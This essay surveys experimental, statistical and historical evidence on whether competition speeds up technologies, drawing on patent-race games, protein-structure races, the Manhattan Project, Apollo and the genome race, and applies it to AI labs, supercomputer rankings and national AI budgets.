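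Results found in this way deserve less weight than registered ones, because about one in twenty relationships will pass the 5% test by chance even when there is no real effect. Choosing among statistical models creates further chances for a false positive. In the main analysis, the rival effect passes much stricter tests than 5%, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. But in the model that the researchers had registered for testing attitudes to risk, which accounts for differences between pairs in their usual level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the 5% threshold. Under that model, the same player would go from 50% to 57%.

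Even a solid correlation wouldn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because a rival's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal for this reason. A cleaner test would record how people respond when a computer makes the rival's choices at random.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. In the raw averages, trailing players chose Unsafe more often than leaders did. In the fullest analysis, being one step further behind raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only if both players chose Safe in the previous round. That result is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates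 suggest that leaders were slightly more likely than trailing players to choose it again. The effect of position is hard to measure here because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead. Reckless players will therefore often be leading, which can hide an effect of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the pressure to copy success is strong, always playing Unsafe takes over at the 10% cap. At 60%, the winning strategy is to play Unsafe first and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to play Safe first and then copy. A noisier version reproduces the broad pattern in the experiment. However, the researchers chose these strategies because of the regression results and fitted the noise to the same players' choices, so the model is an interpretation of the data, not separate evidence.

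The experiment has a more basic problem as a test of whether rivalry speeds up development. Every player had a rival, so the results don't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe alone. They might have chosen it often, because it paid more in every round. Players also couldn't make the technology arrive sooner, since the game ended by chance however far they had gone. They could change how far they advanced, but the rules fixed the gain from choosing Unsafe at 1.5 steps a round instead of 1. Choosing Unsafe 64% of the time therefore gives an average of 1.32 steps a round, and choosing it 56% of the time gives 1.28. Because the 50% gain is an assumption of the game, the experiment can't show whether a real lab that skipped precautions would move 50% faster or only 5%.

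### Changing the number of rivals

Schmidt, Fey and Thoma (2017), in *Competition and Incentives*, randomly assigned 130 people in Munich to play managers of firms with no rivals, one rival or three. Over 20 rounds, each manager bought "effort" on a scale from 0 to 100, and more effort made a project to cut the firm's costs more likely to succeed. The experimenters adjusted the bonuses so that a manager who cared only about money, and expected rivals to care only about money too, would choose 40 regardless of the number of rivals.

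Managers without a rival chose an average effort of 50.4, compared with 63.5 for those with one rival and 59.5 for those with three. The gap between having a rival and having none is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between one rival and three could easily be. Extreme choices changed most, with lone managers choosing the maximum effort in less than 2% of rounds, compared with 14.3% for managers with one rival and 16.8% for those with three.

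This is better evidence that competition changes behaviour, because chance decided who faced a rival. The effect on success was smaller than the effect on effort. A manager who buys 50.4 units, the average without a rival, succeeds about 61% of the time, and one who buys 63.5, the average with a rival, succeeds about 69% of the time. If two firms both made the lone manager's average effort, at least one would succeed in about 85% of rounds, compared with about 90% when both made the extra effort. Most of the improvement over a single firm therefore comes from having a second attempt, as it did in the patent-race calculations. The extra 13 units also cost a manager only about five euro cents a round, and a company deciding whether to build another data centre may react less strongly to a rival.

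In a second experiment, Schmidt and colleagues tested why rivals matter. In one version, managers saw how much effort a competitor had made before choosing their own. In the other, managers faced the same odds and payments without a competitor, because the instructions described the competitor's success as bad market conditions. The most profitable choice was the same in every case. Average effort was again higher with a human rival, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Managers worked harder when their rival had worked harder, whereas those without a rival eased off when market conditions were worse. The researchers think this fits envy or a dislike of falling behind better than a simple pleasure in winning. It also resembles the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han observed.

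Real competition also changes the value of success, which Schmidt and colleagues deliberately held constant. In *Competition and innovation*, Darai, Sacco and Schmutzler (2010) let the profits from research depend on the market that followed. Raising the number of firms from two to four reduced average investment per firm, while making firms compete on price instead of quantity increased it. So more competition can raise or lower investment, depending on its form.

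Total research can rise even when each firm invests less. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, ran an experiment in which success depended partly on luck, and found strong support for the prediction that larger groups spend more in total. In such experiments, each added player can bring a new budget, so the result may not apply to labs that divide a fixed pool of chips and researchers.

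### Leaders and followers

How hard people try in a race may depend on how close it is. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known model of a patent race with several stages. The model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that the race will become a near-monopoly as the gap grows. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a wider gap did not produce a near-monopoly. Players who were level invested more as they neared the finish, as the model predicts, but Zizzo found that investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the extra effort near the end may have had little to do with the rival.

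Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, obtained results closer to theory. They gave some players a head start and had each pair race to a fixed level of knowledge. In each round, players chose no, low or high effort, with high effort costing more than three times as much as low effort. If both players made some effort, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work. Players who were level tried hardest, leaders came next, and followers tried least.

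That need not contradict the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, because the two games have different payoffs for trying to catch up. A follower in Kassab and Xie's race has to pay for extra effort and gets nothing back after losing, so giving up saves money. In the Safe and Unsafe game, the faster option pays more immediately, and a player who stays behind never faces the setback. A lab that has fallen behind could plausibly do both, spending less on a race it expects to lose while cutting the precautions that slow it down.

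The race in Kassab and Xie's game ends when a player reaches the target, so more effort can end it sooner. In the theoretical solution, players who are level both choose high effort, and each gains three points a round, two from their own work and one from the other's. Once a follower is at least two points behind, it stops making any effort, and the leader drops to low effort and gains one point a round. A close race thus moves three times as fast as a lopsided one. Real players followed this solution only loosely, but the order of their effort levels suggests that a rival increases speed most when the race is close.

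Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found a similar split when they varied how much firms earned while level. Lower earnings, which represented tougher competition, made level firms invest more, because pulling ahead let them escape it. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, firms that were behind invested less. Catching up had become less attractive because neither firm earned much once they were level.

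Players in a close race may try harder for reasons other than rivalry, though. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) studied races that continued after each prize. Investment was again highest when players were close, but this could be explained by a model in which people make mistakes, though less often when they would lose more money, and have no special wish to beat the other player. Most of these races also drifted towards a settled leader, so thephase of close competition and high investment tended not to last.

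Cooperation may be hardest to sustain near the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their research investment together or separately. Players who started even were more likely to cooperate at first than players in races where one started ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Abraham and colleagues' model predicts similar behavior from governments that believe AGI is close.

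## What past races in science and technology did to speed

In the laboratory games, the experimenters decided how much progress extra effort would bring. Historical records cover real progress, but nobody assigned rivals at random, so each study is only as reliable as its comparison between research with a race and research without one.

### Scientists who expect a rival

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines whether competition makes scientists faster by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their field has unusually good records of how long the work takes, because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, lists when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. Hill and Stein measured the time between those dates for 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before.

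Hill and Stein couldn't observe how worried each team was about losing to a rival, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what the team could have known at the start, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between two teams than those at the 10th percentile. Teams also finished them about two and a half months sooner, or 11% of the typical 1.8 years, and the structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Among projects run by the same lead scientist, the quality gap remains, but the time difference is smaller and could be due to chance.

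Important proteins might also be easier or harder to solve, regardless of competition. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins, whereas ordinary labs spent less time on them. If both groups faced the same scientific difficulties, the difference between these patterns is the effect of competition, which shortened work on important proteins by just over four months, or 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

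But the consortia, which cared least about winning, were faster than the competing labs however important the protein was, by more than a year on average. This was partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper and partly because their proteins tended to be simpler. It is still quite possible that releasing data without waiting for a paper saved more time in this field than competition did.

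Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists how long an imaginary project would take them, and randomly varied whether the question mentioned a likely competitor. The 309 who replied, out of just over 3,000, gave an average of 17 months without a competitor and 11 months with one. Researchers in every other field surveyed also said they would hurry. However, these answers are guesses about an imagined situation, and they cover more of the work than the archive does. The archive measures time only from when a team has grown a usable crystal, and growing one can be the slowest step.

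Rushing can produce a rough result sooner but delay a better one. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a sharp structure in a year or a blurrier one in six months. If she rushes, the first structure arrives six months earlier, but anyone who needs the sharp version has to start almost from scratch and spend a full year on it, so it arrives six months later. About 35% of the competing labs' structures fall short of a common standard of sharpness for designing drugs. Similarly, a lab might rush out an AGI system that passes some tests of general ability and then need to rebuild it before it could do most jobs reliably.

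*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same archive, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. If scientists hurry for a reward that small, AI labs that expect far more from winning might hurry more. But structural biologists already had a method that worked, and the measured time savings came in the last stage of a project. Rivalry may speed up a lab much less when it doesn't yet know which method will work.

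### Competition across whole industries

Even if projects get faster, an industry may not invent more, because some firms may give up when competition gets tougher. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 firms. It measured invention by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. It measured competition by profit margins, since firms with strong competitors can't charge much above cost.

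Patenting first rose with competition and then fell. The preferred estimate puts the peak at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the median industry, with lower margins indicating more competition. The fitted curve implies about 36% fewer patents in an industry with a 10% margin than in one at the peak, and about 31% fewer at a 1% margin. So in an industry near the median, either more or less competition would have reduced patenting.

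Causation could also run the other way, because a successful inventor can drive competitors out. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and rulings by Britain's competition authority. The curve barely changed when they did this. It also had the same shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but they had less data for this and the result was not statistically significant.

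Their explanation relies on the same split as in the laboratory races: when competition gets tougher, level firms invest more and followers invest less. Tougher competition also leaves more industries with a clear leader, so the followers' cuts eventually outweigh the level firms' increases.

The leading AI labs look more like closely matched firms, which would put them among the firms that competition spurs on. Their profit margins can't confirm this, because a lab that spends nearly all its revenue on research will have a thin margin even if it has few competitors. The British data also count inventions of every kind, and an industry could produce more patents without reaching any particular goal sooner.

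### Public money and private research

Rivalry between countries often affects companies through defence spending. This could slow private research if specialised engineers are scarce, because government projects may take them from private ones, as the economics site VoxEU explains. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested for this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, so the researchers relied on changes in research funding that they could predict from defence spending.

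The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by 5 to 6%. In a 2020 draft of the study, each dollar of American defence research brought 52 cents of extra private research, according to the think tank ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021). Pallante, Russo and Roventini found a weaker effect in American states from 1968 to 2017. They estimated that 10% more military research brought only 1.1 to 1.4% more private research, according to another ITIF *Fact of the Week* (2021).

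Moretti and colleagues also found that government research spending in one country increased private research spending in the same industry abroad. A race could explain this, but foreign firms might also have invested more because they had learned something useful. The researchers found that the extra private research raised productivity, so not all of the money went on higher salaries, but they didn't measure when any particular technology arrived.

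The Second World War was a much larger shock. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran American wartime research, signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compared clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that came from OSRD work. Heavily funded and unfunded clusters had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded ones produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

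One of the largest increases was in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the government concentrated its radar research. Electronics patenting there in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level. Across the funded clusters, much of the growth came from firms and inventors who had taken no part in the war work. Some had moved in from elsewhere, so part of the clusters' growth was patenting that other places lost. But after the war, patenting in the funded technologies also grew faster in the United States than abroad, which suggests a national gain. The comparison somewhat overstates that gain, because the war had badly damaged several other leading industrial countries.

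A race can therefore raise the pace of research long after it ends, because the people and companies it brings together remain. It can also change the direction of research. Gross and Sampat found a lasting shift in American invention towards electronics and communications, which may have reduced invention in other fields. An AI race could similarly speed up AI and slow down brain emulation, as AI companies hire away engineers whom both fields need.

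Lack of money limited research more in 1940 than it limits frontier labs now. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, so there were many capable scientists it had never paid to work on its problems. More funding would help less at labs that already compete for the same few researchers.

### The Manhattan Project

People who propose a crash programme tend to invoke the Manhattan Project, but Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that it grew out of only one of dozens of wartime programmes. The project began with fear of a rival. In August 1939, eight months after German chemists discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one.

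The fear alone didn't produce much speed. The first government grant was $6,000, and large-scale work began only after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready during the war. This fits Levin and Maas's argument that money helps only once researchers can divide a problem into parts. After that, the government saved time by building plants for several methods of enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium, before it knew which would work best. When the first design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, Los Alamos moved much of its staff to another design it was already studying.

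The German threat was much smaller than the Americans believed. In early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. American investigators learned how little the Germans had achieved from papers captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he no longer had a reason to be there, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb ten weeks later.

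So a mistaken belief about a rival helped start the project, and the project continued after that belief was abandoned. By then the factories existed, the scientists were close to a bomb, and the war against Japan continued. The war complicates the lesson, because the United States still had an enemy, though no longer a competitor for the bomb. But the case suggests that an AI programme could survive the discovery that its foreign rival was far behind, especially if its leaders had found other uses for the technology.

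Nobody knows when an atomic bomb would have arrived without the fear of Germany. Physicists around the world knew about fission by early 1939, so some country would probably have built one eventually. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, but that gap doesn't show how long a bomb would have taken without that fear, because Soviet spies had obtained the American design and the first Soviet bomb copied it. If AI companies can't protect their models and methods, a crash programme could speed up its rivals' work as well as its own.

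### The race to the Moon

The space race shows more clearly how rivalry affects a budget. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the next year. In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. Its contractors employed 30,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. NASA landed the first astronauts on the Moon in July 1969.

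NASA's funding fell after the United States had won the race to the Moon. Its share of the federal budget was 4.4% in 1966, 1.9% in 1970, and between 0.75 and 1% from 1975 to the end of the century. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, and nobody walked on it again in the following fifty years. This is about as close as history comes to showing the same goal with and without a race, and it suggests that rivalry brought the landing forward by decades. The later years aren't a fair comparison, since a second programme of landings was worth less than the first. Hardly anyone except a government had a reason to pay for a Moon landing in the 1960s, whereas AGI would have commercial buyers, so rivalry should bring AGI forward by much less than it did Apollo.

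Kantor and Whalley asked whether the spending made the wider economy more inventive. NASA had looked for the most capable firms, which might have grown anyway. To address this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 for industries and counties that already specialised in them. This let them compare places by how useful they would be in a space race, without relying on NASA's choices.

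*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) concludes that NASA spending had modest economic effects. Companies with NASA contracts grew by 35 to 50%, but they didn't become much more productive, and other industries in the same county didn't share in the growth. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The paper's 2023 draft estimated $1.60, so the 30-cent figure deserves some caution.

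In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the Apollo programme put together existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". That is a large effect for anyone who cares about when a technology arrives. NASA could use money to speed up the work because the physics of getting to the Moon was well understood and most of what remained was engineering. A race could speed up AGI in the same way if labs can build it by scaling up and combining existing methods. If something fundamental is missing, Apollo provides little evidence about how quickly more money would lead to its discovery.

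### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In sequencing the human genome, a public project had already published a schedule when a private rival appeared. The Human Genome Project, an international effort led by the United States, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the public work. The project's leaders then brought their dates forward twice:

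| Milestone | Target before Celera | Later targets | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public working draft, about 90% of the genome | No official target | End of 2001, then spring 2000 | June 2000 |
| Public finished sequence | 2005 | End of 2003 | April 2003 |
| Celera's sequence | None | 2001 | June 2000, as a draft |

The finished sequence came about 2.4 years earlier than planned, a third of the time that remained when Celera appeared. The draft was a new and easier milestone, so its earlier date makes the effect of competition look larger than it was. The draft had about 150,000 gaps, whereas the finished version the project described in 2004 had 341. Even that version left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that scientists did not sequence until 2022.

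Rivalry doesn't account for all of the 2.4 years. Some of the project's leading scientists had wanted to speed up since 1994, and costs were already falling. A much faster sequencing machine also came on the market at about the time Celera started, and its maker, Celera's parent company, sold it to both sides. The public project would surely have bought some of these machines without a competitor, though perhaps fewer and later. But large scientific projects often run late, and if this one would have missed its 2005 target without a rival, competition may have saved more time than the schedule suggests.

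The public project also helped Celera more than Celera helped it. The project released its data every day, and Celera used them in its own assembly while restricting access to the result and seeking patents on genes. Without the public data, Celera would have needed longer. Followers in AI can save time in the same way when leaders publish their methods or release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

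The genome was an ideal target for a race because scientists knew roughly how many letters it contained, had already sequenced smaller genomes, and could go faster by buying more machines. AI labs can buy more compute, but nobody knows what fraction of the work towards AGI they have done. A saving of a third is therefore a plausible upper range for the last stretch of a well-defined technical project, but a poor guide to how long a project will take if it still lacks a workable method.

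### Races that failed

The bomb, the Moon landing and the genome are famous because they succeeded, and looking only at successes makes almost any motive for effort seem effective. The United States also spent about fifteen years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1958 a leading aviation magazine falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. Kennedy cancelled the American programme in 1961, and neither country ever put one into service.

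Japan and the United States competed to advance AI in the 1980s, but neither came close to building machines with general intelligence. In 1982 Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. American fear of falling behind helped DARPA win funding for its Strategic Computing Initiative. An observer in 1983 could have wrongly concluded from the rivalry, growing budgets and ambitious deadlines that such machines would soon arrive.

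Copying the organisation of a successful race does not necessarily reproduce its result. In 1971 President Nixon called for a campaign against cancer with the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Cancer turned out to be many diseases with no single engineering solution, and President Biden was still promoting a "Cancer Moonshot" half a century later.

This problem affects the statistical studies less, because both Aghion, Bloom and colleagues and Moretti and colleagues included industries whether or not they produced a breakthrough. Hill and Stein's data also include losing teams, but only those that submitted a structure to the archive. Teams that never managed to grow a crystal, or that gave up after hearing about a competitor, are missing. Hill and Stein's figures therefore describe how much rivalry speeds up work that succeeds, and leave out the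 projects it caused people to abandon.

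## Supercomputer rankings and national investment

Countries have competed for decades to own the fastest supercomputer. The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a benchmark result. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place from the United States. This is weak evidence of who leads in AI, because the list omits most of the largest AI machines and the benchmark is unlike AI training.

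### What the TOP500 measures

The ranking depends on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The usual method takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, so dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed. Solving ten million equations takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A computer running at one exaflop per second (a billion billion operations per second) would finish in about 11 minutes.

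HPL requires answers with 64-bit precision, which is about 16 significant digits. Simulations of the climate or a nuclear explosion often need that much, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with less precision, so AI labs mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. These take up less memory and need simpler circuits, and a chip designed for AI can process them many times faster than 64-bit numbers.

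A second test, HPL-MxP, comes a little closer to AI work. It solves the same kind of equations but does most of the arithmetic at low precision, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. The order of the machines changes a great deal, as the results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) show:

| Machine and country | HPL, exaflops per second | HPL-MxP, exaflops per second |
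|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, United States | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.012 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.000 | 7.92 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 0.135 | 3.3 |

LineShine leads El Capitan by 21.5% on HPL but is less than half as fast on the mixed-precision test. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built with Nvidia's AI chips, ranked only 21st on the main list. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 at 64-bit arithmetic but only 2.4 times as fast at mixed precision.

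The difference comes from LineShine's design. It has 13.8 million cores in Chinese-designed processors and, unlike the other four exascale machines, no graphics processors or other accelerators. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the small gain from mixed precision suggests that the machine lacks dedicated hardware for low-precision arithmetic. American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips, help explain why it has none.

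### Slower turnover on the list

The top ten machines on the TOP500 list were the same in November 2026 as in June. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. There were 45 a year earlier (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025) and between 39 and 48 on each of the four lists from 2022 and 2023 (ServeTheHome, *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis*, 2023).

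The 500 machines' combined speed still rose by 4.4% in those six months, to 19.57 exaflops, after rising by 25% in the six months before. LineShine's speed alone equals nearly three-fifths of that earlier increase, so a single submission can change the apparent pace of the whole field. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the list's organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories", large data centres for AI. The number of new entries could therefore shrink even as AI computing booms.

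### Ten years of growth

The last Chinese machine to lead the list was Sunway TaihuLight, which held first place from June 2016 until June 2018. It ran at 93 petaflops. LineShine, at 2,198 petaflops, is about 24 times as fast, which is 4.6 doublings in ten years, or one every 2.2 years.

Most of the increase in performance came from better technology. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts of power, 2.7 times as much as TaihuLight's 15.4, and does 8.6 times as much work per unit of electricity. A government that wants to win can pay for a bigger machine almost at once, but it has to wait for more efficient chips.

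The leading AI supercomputers have sped up much more than the TOP500's leading machine. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim estimated in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputers had become about 2.5 times as fast each year since 2019, doubling in speed every nine months. Over six years that is a factor of about 240, while the speed of the TOP500's leading machine rose by a factor of 12 between June 2019 and June 2025. The two figures measure speed at different kinds of arithmetic, and some of the AI machines' gain came from chips that specialise in low precision, but that can't account for most of the twentyfold gap.

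More recent estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, suggest that the boom has continued. 翁 reports Epoch's estimates that the AI computing power the world adds each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year and that the total already equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. These figures cover worldwide purchases, so they aren't directly comparable with the speed of one machine. But if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the installed total will soon grow at nearly the same rate.

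Pilz and colleagues attributed the growth of AI machines about equally to more chips and faster chips, each contributing a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. At that rate, the number of chips in a leading machine rose about 17-fold in six years, while the power use of the leading Chinese supercomputer rose less than threefold in ten years. Rivalry can quickly affect the number of chips, which depends mainly on how much someone is willing to pay. Competition therefore has more room to speed up AI computing than it had with scientific computing, at least until factories and power stations can't keep up.

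### The race to an exaflop

TaihuLight alarmed American officials when it arrived in 2016. It was about five times as fast as the best American machine and used Chinese chips. That autumn, experts at a meeting of the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy warned that the United States could lose its lead in supercomputing. The department also moved its target for a first exascale machine (one exaflop per second) from 2023 to 2021.

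Frontier reached an exaflop in May 2022, about a year ahead of the old target and a year behind the new one. Aurora, which the department had chosen to meet the 2021 deadline, did not pass an exaflop on the list until 2024 because Intel repeatedly delayed its chips. Chinese competition probably helped bring the first American machine forward, but only by months or a year, and the money couldn't prevent the delays in chip production. We can't assume the original schedule would have held without that competition.

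China may have built an exascale supercomputer before the United States, although the official record puts the United States first. insideHPC (2025) reports that China is known to have several exascale machines, although China's own list of its most powerful supercomputers includes none, as Data Center Dynamics also noted. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* (2022), a founder of the TOP500 said that the new Chinese machines existed and that researchers had published papers about using them, but that nobody had officially submitted them. LineShine also looks like a more sudden advance than it was, because the TOP500 omits the Chinese machines that came between it and TaihuLight.

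### When China stopped submitting

Published accounts disagree about when China withdrew from the list. insideHPC gives 2017, Jon Peddie Research (2026) says China had submitted no results since 2019, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023.

China did not stop all submissions in 2017, because TOP500 reports that the number of Chinese systems on the list rose from 219 to 227 during the second half of 2019, and the total can't rise unless new machines enter. TechSpot reported in 2023 that China had added one system that year. By June 2024 the organisers were saying that China "did not report a single new machine", in a statement quoted in insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024). Reuters' date is therefore the best one for when China stopped submitting new systems of any kind.

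The earlier dates make more sense for China's most powerful machines. An unnamed Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that research institutions had stopped sending data because of worsening relations with the United States. Commercial operators may have kept submitting ordinary clusters for a while after the national laboratories began hiding their best ones. According to insideHPC, the usual explanation is fear that disclosure would bring further American sanctions.

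Faster machines push older ones off the bottom of the TOP500 list, so a country that submits nothing new slowly disappears from it. China had 227 systems on the list in November 2019, 134 in June 2023 and 80 in June 2024. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China produced several exascale machines in the same years, so the falling totals are not evidence that its supercomputing collapsed.

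LineShine didn't end the secrecy altogether. The November 2026 list has one other notable Chinese newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system that runs on Chinese processors and accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The organisers received no other submissions of large Chinese systems. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition, but not by LineShine's speed. Experts Reuters interviewed thought China wanted to show that it could design its own chips. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California went further, saying China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

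### The missing AI companies

Most of the companies that own the largest AI machines don't submit them to the Top500 list. Microsoft is a partial exception, with its Eagle machine in seventh place. Running HPL, the benchmark behind the ranking, ties up an expensive machine for hours, and a good score does little to attract AI customers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted that xAI and OpenAI were absent from the June 2025 list.

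Pilz and colleagues estimated that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. This is a judgement, since nobody has published HPL results for those machines, but the companies' share of the chips makes it plausible. According to Epoch AI figures cited by 翁, five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

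Even a complete list would be a poor measure of AI progress. HPL-MxP still measures how fast a machine solves equations, whereas training a large model also requires moving huge amounts of data among thousands of chips and keeping them running for months. A machine's contribution to AGI also depends on what its owner uses it for. The United States uses El Capitan to maintain its nuclear weapons, so a somewhat slower machine used only to train language models could contribute far more.

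### Comparing public budgets

Announced budgets are an unreliable measure of how hard governments are racing, because the figures often can't be compared. Some cover one year and others twenty. Many include private money that a government hopes to attract, and many are for chip factories or for helping businesses use AI, rather than for research into more capable systems.

Annual research spending is the closest thing to a common measure. American civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that China spent $2.0 to $8.4 billion on public AI research in 2018, including military work. The range is wide because China publishes few details. The European Commission says the EU's central programmes invest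 about €1 billion a year in AI, not counting member states' own spending. The Gulf governments publish no comparable figures.

The announcements that attract attention are much larger:

| Government | Annual public AI research | Larger announcement | What the larger figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.8 billion (civilian, 2023) | $1 billion partnership with AMD (2025) | Two supercomputers, with company money as well as public money |
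| China | $2.0–8.4 billion (2018 estimate, with military) | 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion (2025) | A fund for several technologies over 20 years, including private and local money |
| European Union | €1 billion (central programmes) | €200 billion (2025) | AI investment of all kinds, €150 billion of it from private investors |
| Saudi Arabia | No comparable figure | Up to $10 billion with AMD (2025) | Data centres over five years, through a company that the state's investment fund owns |

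Spread evenly over its 20 years, the Chinese fund comes to 50 billion yuan a year, or about $7 billion. That would have to cover AI, quantum technology, hydrogen energy and other fields. China also set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund specifically for AI companies in January 2025. Funds of this kind buy stakes in companies over several years and are meant to recover the money, so they should not be counted as research budgets.

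Some of the announced money has already produced machines. Roach reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) that Lux, the first of the two computers in the American deal, entered the November 2026 list in 14th place. The $1 billion for that deal was not all federal spending, because the companies were to supply machines and capital while the Department of Energy housed the computers and shared their use.

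The Genesis Mission has a similar gap between ambition and money. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to bring together the computers and data of the national laboratories and private companies, and his executive order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order did not provide a budget, but the Department of Energy announced just over $320 million of related investments the following month. The programme mainly aims to make scientific research more productive by using AI, although better tools for science could also help people who design AI systems.

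Levin and Maas calculated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. The $1.8 billion for civilian AI research in 2023 was about 0.0065%, or roughly a sixtieth of that share. This comparison leaves out military research and company spending, and companies now spend far more on data centres than governments spend on AI research. But no published American research budget for AI has come close to the size of those two crash programmes.

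China may rely more on public money. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from government. That money is mostly for buildings and equipment, so comparing it with the American research budget would exaggerate the difference. The fairer comparison is with spending on American data centres, nearly all of which comes from companies.

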